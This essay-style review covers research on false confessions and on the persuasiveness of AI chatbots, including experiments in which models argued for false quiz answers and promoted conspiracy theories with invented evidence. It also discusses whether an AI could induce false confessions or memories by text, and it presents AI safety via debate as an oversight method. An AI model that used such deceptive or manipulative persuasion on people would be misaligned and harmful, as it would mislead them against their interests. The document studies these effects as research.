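Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, combined 29 such experiments, most of them with American students. They compared accusatory methods with simply asking people to confess, and with "information-gathering" interviews, in which the interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and presents real evidence strategically. Accusatory methods tripled the odds that an innocent person would confess compared with simply asking (odds ratio 3.03, 95% confidence interval 1.83 to 5.02). If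 6% of innocent people would confess when simply asked, about 16% would confess under accusatory methods.

Accusatory methods had no clear effect on how often guilty people confessed (odds ratio 1.33, interval 0.85 to 2.10). Information-gathering more than doubled the odds of a true confession and showed no sign of increasing false ones. The method that relies more on real evidence was therefore better at getting the truth, while pressure and lies mainly raised confessions among innocent people. The results varied a lot between experiments, and Catlin and colleagues warn that publication bias may have inflated the figures for false confessions.

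### Sleep deprivation

Steven Frenda and colleagues (2016) tested whether sleep loss makes people more willing to sign a false confession. Their 88 participants did computer tasks after being warned that pressing the Escape key would destroy data. On a later visit, half slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, everyone was asked to sign a written summary of their earlier visit, which falsely stated that they had pressed the key. On the first request, 18% of the rested participants and 50% of the sleep-deprived ones signed. Those who refused were asked again, which brought the totals to 39% and 68%.

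This is a large effect, although with 44 people in each group the true difference on the first request could be between about 13 and 50 percentage points. Nobody threatened the participants or questioned them for hours, but signing also had almost no consequences, and some tired people may have signed without reading carefully. Signing a form to get home to bed doesn't necessarily mean that a sleepless person would be unable to resist a murder accusation.

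A review, *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, calls the experimental evidence preliminary. It also describes Danial Williams, an American sailor who falsely confessed to a murder between 5 and 6 a.m., after 11 hours of interrogation. His situation was much closer to that of the woman with the heart medicine than anything in the laboratory, but a single case can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of the questioning.

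Sleep loss can affect memory as well as willingness to sign. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) kept some of 58 young adults awake for a night and gave the participants misleading information about something they had seen earlier. When later asked what they remembered, the sleep-deprived participants included more of the misleading information than the rested ones did. The same effect appeared in people, including adolescents, who slept only five hours a night for a week. A tired suspect may therefore be more likely to absorb a detective's version of events.

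### Implanted memories of crime

Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) tried to make people remember crimes they had never committed. They interviewed 60 Canadian students in three sessions of roughly 40 minutes, about a week apart. The students' parents had supplied real details from their childhood, such as the name of a friend. The interviewer described one event that had happened and one that hadn't. For half the students, the false event was a theft or an assault between the ages of 11 and 14 that had led to contact with the police.

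The interviewer told students that their parents had reported the event, mixed real details into the story, and said that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough. When students couldn't remember, the interviewer asked them to picture how it might have happened and to practise this at home. Shaw and Porter reported that 21 of the 30 students accused of a crime (70%) developed a false memory of it.

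Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek (2018) objected that this figure combined false memories with false beliefs. A student who says "I suppose I must have hit her, and it was probably outside the school" has accepted the accusation and speculated about it, but doesn't claim to remember it. When Wade and her colleagues recoded the interviews using criteria from earlier research, only about 26% to 30% counted as false memories, which is close to the average in other studies that tried to implant childhood memories.

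The lower figure is the better estimate of how often people came to remember the crime. But many of the others still came to believe they had probably committed it, and a false belief is enough for an internalised confession. On the other hand, students who accepted that they had stolen something at 12 faced no punishment and had little reason to insist on their innocence. They also had good reason to believe their parents, who would be more likely to remember such an event correctly than to invent it.

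### Manipulation, deception and incentives

When an innocent person confesses, the main cause is often false information rather than a serious flaw in reasoning. The typist who believes a false witness and the suspect who believes that fingerprints make conviction certain may both reason well from what they have been told, like the woman who trusted a forged trial. Knowing that the police may lie would protect them more than better logic would.

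Real threats and offers can make a false confession sensible even when nobody lies to the suspect. Kassin and colleagues recount that in the Salem witch trials of 1692, 55 people confessed to witchcraft, and the court executed 19 who did not. An accused person could reasonably have confessed to save their life. Some of the innocent students in Russano's study may also have preferred a small but certain penalty to the risk of a bigger one.

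Sleep deprivation is best described as manipulation, because tiredness has nothing to do with whether the person is guilty. Minimisation is harder to classify. It plays on shame and the wish to be understood, but it also hints at a light sentence, and a false hint deceives the suspect about incentives. In Russano's study, excuses without an explicit offer raised false confessions from 6% to 18%, and some of that increase probably came from students who inferred that signing would keep them out of trouble.

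The case records can't show how much each of these contributes. Most of the interrogations went unrecorded, and the same detective usually lied, threatened, offered excuses and kept the suspect awake. The high proportion of children and people with intellectual disabilities suggests that weaker resistance matters, but these groups are also more likely to believe a lie about evidence or misunderstand the consequences of confessing.

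### What would carry over to a text conversation

Much of an interrogator's power comes from controlling the suspect. An interrogator can isolate someone, question them for twelve hours and keep them awake all night only if they can't leave or think they can't. A person in a text conversation can close the window, go to bed, check the evidence and ask a friend or lawyer. A persuader might reach someone who is already isolated or awake at 4 a.m., but would have to find such people instead of creating those conditions.

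Threats and promises require real or apparent power over the person. A detective visibly has that power, while a stranger who claims by text to be a police officer can appear to have some of it only until the person checks the claim.

A persuader can present false evidence and offer excuses using only words, and written evidence may work better than pictures. Catlin and colleagues describe a dissertation experiment in which people confessed most often after reading false evidence as text, while a faked photograph had no more effect than no evidence. The persuader doesn't have to be intimidating either. When experimenters falsely accused 120 people of stealing a gift voucher, a friendly interviewer obtained more false confessions than a stern one.

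The laboratory studies show that a few minutes of talk can produce a false confession without custody or exhaustion. But the participants were face to face with an experimenter, and they admitted to minor offences or to accidents they might really have caused. The people who confessed to murder had much more to lose, but they were in custody, often for many hours. Neither kind of evidence shows that words alone could get someone who is free to leave to falsely confess to something as serious as murder. The trained interrogators in the case records had far more than text to work with, so an AI that matched their results by text alone would have to be a much better persuader than they were.

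Freedom to leave also protects people less if they want to come back. Shaw and Porter's students went home after each interview, practised imagining the crime, and returned a week later. A chatbot could also hold repeated conversations and suggest such exercises, and researchers have begun to test whether chatbots can induce false memories. But Shaw and Porter's interviewer had true childhood details from the students' parents and claimed that the parents were witnesses. A chatbot would need another source of details, and a witness whom the person trusted as much but didn't contact to check the claim.

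## Trials of AI persuaders that argue with information

In the largest trials of AI persuasion, people chat by text about politics and read mostly facts and arguments. They can stop after two exchanges, whereas an interrogator can spend hours wearing down a suspect who isn't free to leave. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led four of these studies.

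### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. The experimenters told a model which position to argue for. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message written by the same model.

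The experimenters then compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training with ten times as much computing power (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
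| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. That difference had a larger effect on persuasion than the 3.2-point gain predicted for a model with a hundred times the computing power.

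The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose one. The experimenters had trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. In the 2025 preprint of the study, this method raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money or computing power could therefore build a fairly strong persuader. Training models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations made no clear difference.

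Psychological techniques were less persuasive than facts. Models that appealed to people's moral values, or drew out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. This may partly reflect how well models of that period carried out the techniques.

Giving the models personal information also helped very little, even though some received people's stated reasons for their view along with their age, politics and education. But every model could learn a person's reasons by talking to them, so the comparison understates how useful those reasons are.

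The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with the position.

### More claims and more false ones

The most persuasive versions of the chatbots also made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to count 466,769 checkable claims and another, with web search, to rate their accuracy. Both models agreed well with professional fact-checkers on a sample. Across the different instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models.

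The raters judged 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the experimenters told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average version made 5.6, with 16% inaccurate. A conversation with the most persuasive chatbots therefore contained roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in an average conversation.

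The false claims may be only a by-product. After controlling for the total number of claims, the experimenters found no sign that more false claims made a chatbot more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict. The models that imitated successful conversations became about 5 percentage points more accurate and stayed just as persuasive.

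These chatbots therefore mixed rational persuasion with deception, intended or not, since some of their claims were false and the true ones were one-sided.

### AI against expert humans

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had chatbots and humans argue for the same ten British policy positions to test whether people can match these systems. The AI models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All the human groups except the ordinary online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

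| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 selected online workers | The best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
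| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues they expected to argue best. The coaching may not have helped them, since the 1-point improvement over their earlier results could be due to chance.

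The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. It normally replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters limited one version of the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). So the AI was no better than the best debaters at using a given number of words, and it won because it could write more than five times as many in each reply.

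This meets the definition of superhuman persuasion for text conversations between strangers. But the setting favored a fast writer. People couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and a debater speaking aloud would say far more than 54 words in 95 seconds. The experimenters also didn't test salespeople, negotiators, politicians, or anyone the listener already knew and trusted.

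#### How claims were related to persuasion

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in average effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and equally associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

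These results suggest that listeners could not tell true claims from false ones in this setting. They don't show which position on each policy was correct, because that would take questions with known answers. The 89% figure also describes averages for only 13 groups, which differed in more than their number of claims. Restricting the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims at once. Still, when Hackenburg and colleagues analysed words and claims together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Humans and AI that made the same number of claims were about equally persuasive.

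Newer chatbots may make more claims without special encouragement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted about 2 claims per message from a recent model, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 trials. Both studies drew their issues from the same set, but they were not a controlled comparison of models.

### Why more claims might persuade

The 2026 trials can't show why making many claims is persuasive. People may treat each claim as evidence. Suppose someone is undecided and each claim is independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.05. Twelve claims would then raise their belief from 50% to 64%, and 37 would raise it to 86%. A careful listener would count overlapping claims only once, and would discount every claim if the speaker had looked only for favourable ones.

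Alternatively, one argument may account for most of the persuasion, and a longer list is more likely to include it. A woman deciding whether to support a new road charge may care only about how it would affect her bus journey. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of addressing that, a list of 12 claims has a 31% chance of including one that does, and a list of 37 has a 68% chance.

The number of claims may also persuade people, regardless of what the claims are. A long list can suggest a strong case or leave people too little time to examine each item. This would be manipulation, since a persuader could produce an equally long list for the opposite position.

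True and false claims persuade equally well, which fits all three explanations, because someone who believes a false claim may treat it as evidence or find it decisive. But the explanations imply different limits. If claims work as evidence, a persuader can keep persuading until it runs out of claims that people believe. If only one argument matters, the persuader can't do better than finding it every time. If a list works only by its length, it should stop working once it is longer than people are willing to read.

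An experiment could separate the explanations by sending messages of the same length at the same speed and changing only their content:

| Change | If each claim works as evidence | If one argument does the work | If length works as a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace half of the claims with restatements of the others | The effect falls | The effect falls | Little changes |
| Keep only the claim that answers the person's main concern, and fill the space with neutral text | Most of the effect disappears | Most of the effect remains | Little changes |
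| Give people time and help to check every claim | True claims keep their effect | True claims keep their effect | The effect falls even for true claims |

Someone who mistakes a restatement for new evidence would respond to it as they would to a new claim, so the experimenters would also need to ask people what they thought they had learned. For the second row, they would have to find out each person's main concern before the conversation.

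Existing studies provide only parts of this test. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that adding meaningless text made messages more persuasive, and that adding more of it generally increased the effect. But the listeners were AI models, and people might notice the padding. Messages with poor or conflicting reasoning were also less persuasive than those with the original reasoning, so content still affected the models.

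*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested versions of an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The original version lowered belief by an average of 10.9 points, while one told to avoid facts and reasoned arguments lowered it by 3.8. A version that wrote half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2 did at least as well as the original. This is evidence that length alone doesn't explain the AI's effect, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. If claims mattered as much as the restricted AI's results suggest, making a third fewer would have weakened the effect by only about 1.5 points, too little to detect reliably.

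If people discount claims from a speaker who is trying to persuade them, an AI should be less persuasive when people are told that persuasion is its aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* found this reduction. Costello and colleagues found no clear reduction when they told people beforehand, but their result is also compatible with the AI losing about half of its effect.

### Arguing back less against a machine

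People may also examine an argument less closely because they think it comes from a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments with Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the person's view.

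People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. With a human, they would have defended their own view and perhaps found weaknesses in the other person's argument.

The persuader needs neither better evidence nor tricks to have this advantage, which can help whether its case is good or bad. The advantage might disappear if people argued back for their own benefit instead of the machine's. The topics also mattered far less to most people than a vote or a medical decision.

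Listeners' beliefs about whether they were talking to a machine probably explain little of the AI's lead over the human debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell them, although some may have guessed. But the AI's long, instant replies could also have left listeners less opportunity to object, whatever they believed.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

Getting people to sign a petition or donate takes more than getting them to agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing required entering their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage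 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who had talked to an AI about something else.

Different versions of the chatbot did best at changing opinions and at getting signatures. Telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies got the most signatures, with a gain of 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how to act gained 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones gained 20.6. How much people said they had learned was strongly related to changes in opinion but not to signing.

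This may be because the two effects involved different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it and needed only a reason to sign now.

Across 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. With so few versions, the true correlation in the first experiment could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they got, which makes a correlation hard to detect. It seems safe to conclude that ranking persuaders by their effect on opinions is a poor guide to their effect on actions, but not that the two effects are unrelated.

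The control group had not discussed the petition, so some of the extra signatures may have come from just hearing about it. Appeals to emotion and anticipated regret can be manipulative, but the strategies' results differed little, so there is little reason to think that manipulation is necessary for this kind of action.

Facts can also help get people to act if the facts are about the action itself. In the last of the 2026 trials against human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve. It raised the average donation by about 21p over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. But people were giving away part of a small windfall, which is much easier to ask for than a regular payment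 from their own income.

### Signs of a practical ceiling

The clearest apparent ceiling is in trials of short written messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages about ten policies on 25,982 Americans. Each message was written by researchers or by one of 24 language models. A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 points. The largest models were barely more persuasive than some with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

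By that paper's formula, a tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points. But according to Bocconi University's summary of the version published in 2025, the best-fitting curve predicts a gain of less than 1 point from the next tenfold increase.

Larger models did better mainly because they more often wrote clearly, stayed on the subject and argued for the side they were assigned. The best models already got full marks on these three things, so Hackenburg and colleagues expected little further gain and estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for models not trained to persuade. But a score that stops at full marks can't distinguish a competent essay from a brilliant one. A new method soon exceeded the estimate when the best conversations in the 2025 trials moved people by 15.9 points, so 12 points was a practical ceiling only for one short message.

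The results for individual humans suggest another practical ceiling. The 2026 trials produced 318 estimates for individual persuaders, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same trials. Persuaders within each group differed very little, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The restricted AI did about as well as the best human group. One would expect these results if nobody can do much better than 10 points with about 50 words every 90 seconds.

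The analysis could still have missed a rare, exceptionally persuasive person. Most persuaders had only about 10 to 25 conversations, so the analysis pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three people appeared significantly more persuasive than the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results if every persuader were as good as the AI.

The averages are also limited because people who already favour a position have less room to move up the scale. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a position and 3.7 among those who were already fairly favourable. Small shifts among people who already agree are therefore weak evidence that they would resist a persuader arguing for a different position.

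The fading of effects may matter more than any limit on how much the first conversation can persuade. In the 2025 trials, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the trials against human experts after five to ten months, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI or the canvassers about Save the Children didn't donate detectably more when they received another bonus about four and a half months later.

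Attitudes formed with little thought tend not to last, so if the AI had persuaded people mainly by overwhelming their judgement, one might expect its effect to fade faster than the humans'. The AI's effect fell to 14% of its initial size and the humans' to 5%, but the human figure is too uncertain to show that the AI's effect lasted longer.

Repeated conversations could make up for some of the fading. If a monthly conversation always added 13 points and 40% of the total effect survived until the next one, the effect would level off at about 22 points immediately after each conversation and about 9 points just before the next. Later conversations might add less as people ran out of new arguments to hear, or more if they came to trust the AI. The trials didn't test this, and they paid people to take part, whereas people outside a trial would have to keep coming back by choice.

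## Experiments on whether truth keeps an advantage when listeners cannot check

Listeners in the 2026 trials seemed unable to tell a chatbot's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, but those trials covered British policy questions with no agreed right answer. To find out whether truth has an advantage, experimenters need questions with known answers and equally skilled persuaders arguing for the right and wrong answers.

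If the listener can follow the case, someone arguing for a true claim should succeed more often, because they can use real evidence and facts that fit together, while someone arguing for a false one has to invent evidence, leave some out or hide a bad step. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander therefore calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that is stronger in the hands of "the good guys", or more precisely whoever is right. Stories, rhetoric and violence work equally well for either side. A health agency can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. Alexander expects both films to be convincing if both sides hire good film-makers, whatever the facts.

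He claims this advantage only under ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. His minimum standards for a useful debate include two people who have chosen to listen to each other, no audience judging who wins, and a way to look up simple facts. Even then he expects slow progress and partial victories.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Alexander, then a young man, found him obviously right. He then found the rebuttals obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle only by reading other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and should believe the professors.

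Refusing to believe any good talker is sound reasoning, since an argument that would sound just as convincing if it were false is no evidence either way. But this policy also blocks true arguments. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. So truth can lose its advantage when listeners believe every good talker or when they believe none.

### Listeners who aren't paying attention

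In 1976 Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a message arguing for a cut in tuition fees while they noted where an X flashed on a screen. The X flashed rarely for some students and often for others. According to Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook summary, mildly distracted students supported the cut when the arguments were strong and opposed it when they were weak. Among highly distracted students, the strength of the arguments made no difference.

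Distraction therefore helps whoever has the worse arguments, though giving distracted people more time to think about the message can undo the effect. But a strong argument in these experiments is one that attentive people find hard to answer, and it need not be true. Attention protects people from arguments with visible faults but not from a well-made forgery, so a liar who can produce one doesn't need to distract them.

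### Right and wrong quiz answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with known answers. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and knew only that the partner might or might not be helpful. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers were not allowed to search the web, so they could check a claim only against what they already knew.

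People working alone got 70% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 82% of the time, and when Claude argued for the wrong answer, they chose that 45% of the time. Comparing 82% with 45% overstates truth's advantage, because people already favored the right answers. Measured from the 70% baseline, honest Claude raised accuracy by 12 points and deceptive Claude lowered it by 15. Human partners shifted it by 8 points in each direction.

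Odds are a better measure here than percentage points, because accuracy had only 30 points to rise and 70 to fall. People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of being right. Honest Claude roughly doubled those odds, to 4.7 to 1, and deceptive Claude roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1. By this measure the two effects were almost equal in size, and people did well overall only because they started with some knowledge.

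In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, deception had a larger effect than honesty. Listeners' accuracy rose from 75% to 84% when the model argued for the right answer and fell to 58% when it argued for the wrong one. The follow-up included questions about finance and conspiracy theories, so the different result may be due to the questions as much as the model.

Part of Claude's lead over humans may come from its tone. Claude used words like "absolutely" and "definitely" more than humans did, and partners who used more of them won more often. This analysis was exploratory, and such words may accompany something else that persuades. If tone matters, it is a good example of Alexander's symmetric weapon, since anyone can say "definitely" about a false claim as easily as a true one.

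### Out of conspiracy theories

Arguments from an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists used to regard as a standard example of beliefs that evidence can't change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 American believers describe a theory and their reasons for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in three exchanges lasting about eight minutes. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had hardly changed two months later, whereas the political effects in Hackenburg's trials mostly faded.

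A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. The AI didn't reduce their belief in it, although that group was too small to conclude much from.

In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. The researchers say the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but *Science* was still evaluating the corrections when it issued the notice. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist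 Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The effect is very probably real, though the exact figures may change.

Related experiments by overlapping teams extend this work to harder cases. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced belief in fraud at the 2020 US election among Republicans who had endorsed such claims. Belief fell most among those who had held it most firmly. Arguments tailored to people's values did no better than arguments tailored to their information.

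If honest persuasion depends on evidence, it should weaken when little evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points. This was roughly half the effect for older theories, though the comparison is rough because the people and the theories differed. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on advice to wait for them. A conversation lowered belief by about 6 points more than a printed list of the known facts did, so some of the effect came from answering the person's own reasons or from the conversation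 itself.

### And into them

In all of these experiments, the AI argued for the better-supported side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both sides with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a random draw decided whether the AI argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In three of the paper's four experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to lie.

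One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for this with invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

The table lists these results beside the quiz results. The quiz figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and the conspiracy figures are changes in belief on a 100-point scale.

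| Persuader | Task | Shift when arguing for the truth | Shift when arguing for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | Quiz | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quiz | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Quiz | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Conspiracy theories | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o as sold | Conspiracy theories | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Conspiracy theories | 17.1 | 23.2 |
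| Gemini 3 Pro | Conspiracy theories | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | Conspiracy theories | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | Conspiracy theories | 11.0 | 4.6 |

The five AI systems in the table that were free to lie about conspiracy theories shifted people's belief by an average of 17 points, whether they argued for the theories or against them. The table leaves out a sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was also free to lie but mostly refused to argue for the theories. People also rated GPT-4o's arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against one. This may be because they had picked theories they half believed, and it is more pleasant to talk to an AI that agrees.

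The largest changes in belief were more often towards the truth. With the version of GPT-4o that had no safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from their theory and 7% moved that far towards it. Some of this gap is due to the scale. People started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points, while anyone who started above 40 could fall by that much.

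The difference was bigger when Costello and colleagues asked people to draft a social media post about the theory and say whether they would publish it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, and those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful when their reputation is at risk. But they didn't publish anything, and beliefs people keep private can still affect how they vote or whether they take a medicine.

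#### Forbidding the AI to lie

In the experiment in the last row of the table, GPT-4o had to use only accurate arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about 60%, while its effect against them hardly changed. This is the clearest sign of an advantage for truth in any of the one-sided experiments, but the drop had two causes. In 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of the usual size, or roughly 7 to 8 points. By that estimate, a little more than half of the loss came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from the conversations in which GPT-4o didn't promote the theory.

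So an AI that mostly sticks to true statements can still lead people towards false conclusions. Only 6% of its claims for the theories were clearly false, compared with 23% when it was free to lie. It stressed suggestive facts and left out the context. Such selective disclosure misleads even a careful reasoner who doesn't know about it. Persuasive power doesn't seem to come mainly from lies. Of the three newer models that complied, Claude Opus 4.6 moved people furthest towards the theories, with 41% of its claims false, and Gemini 3 Pro moved them least, with 89% false.

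Even without instructions to be accurate, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to argue for it. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore give truth an advantage by training a model this way, but listeners who talk to a different model don't benefit.

Corrections did favour truth. After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, it told people in a second conversation that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the experiment with newer models, a similar correction left the effect of honest arguments intact. However, these corrections came immediately and from a source that admitted the deception, neither of which a real deceiver would offer.

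### Giving the listener an opponent

An honest opponent could correct false claims instead. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people supervise AI systems smarter than themselves by having two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

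Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of a ledger with a million entries, which the judge has no time to add up. The AI that claims the total must also state the totals of the first and second halves, and the judge checks that these add up to the claimed figure. If the claimed figure is false, at least one of the half totals must be false too, and the opponent, who has added up the whole ledger, says which. The first AI then has to split that half the same way. After 20 splits they reach a single entry, which the judge looks up. The judge can therefore catch a false total with 20 easy additions and one lookup.

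Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect play, this kind of debate can settle far harder questions than a judge could settle by checking one AI's written proof. They also tested a simple version on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program was right 89% of the time. The debaters could not fake the pixels.

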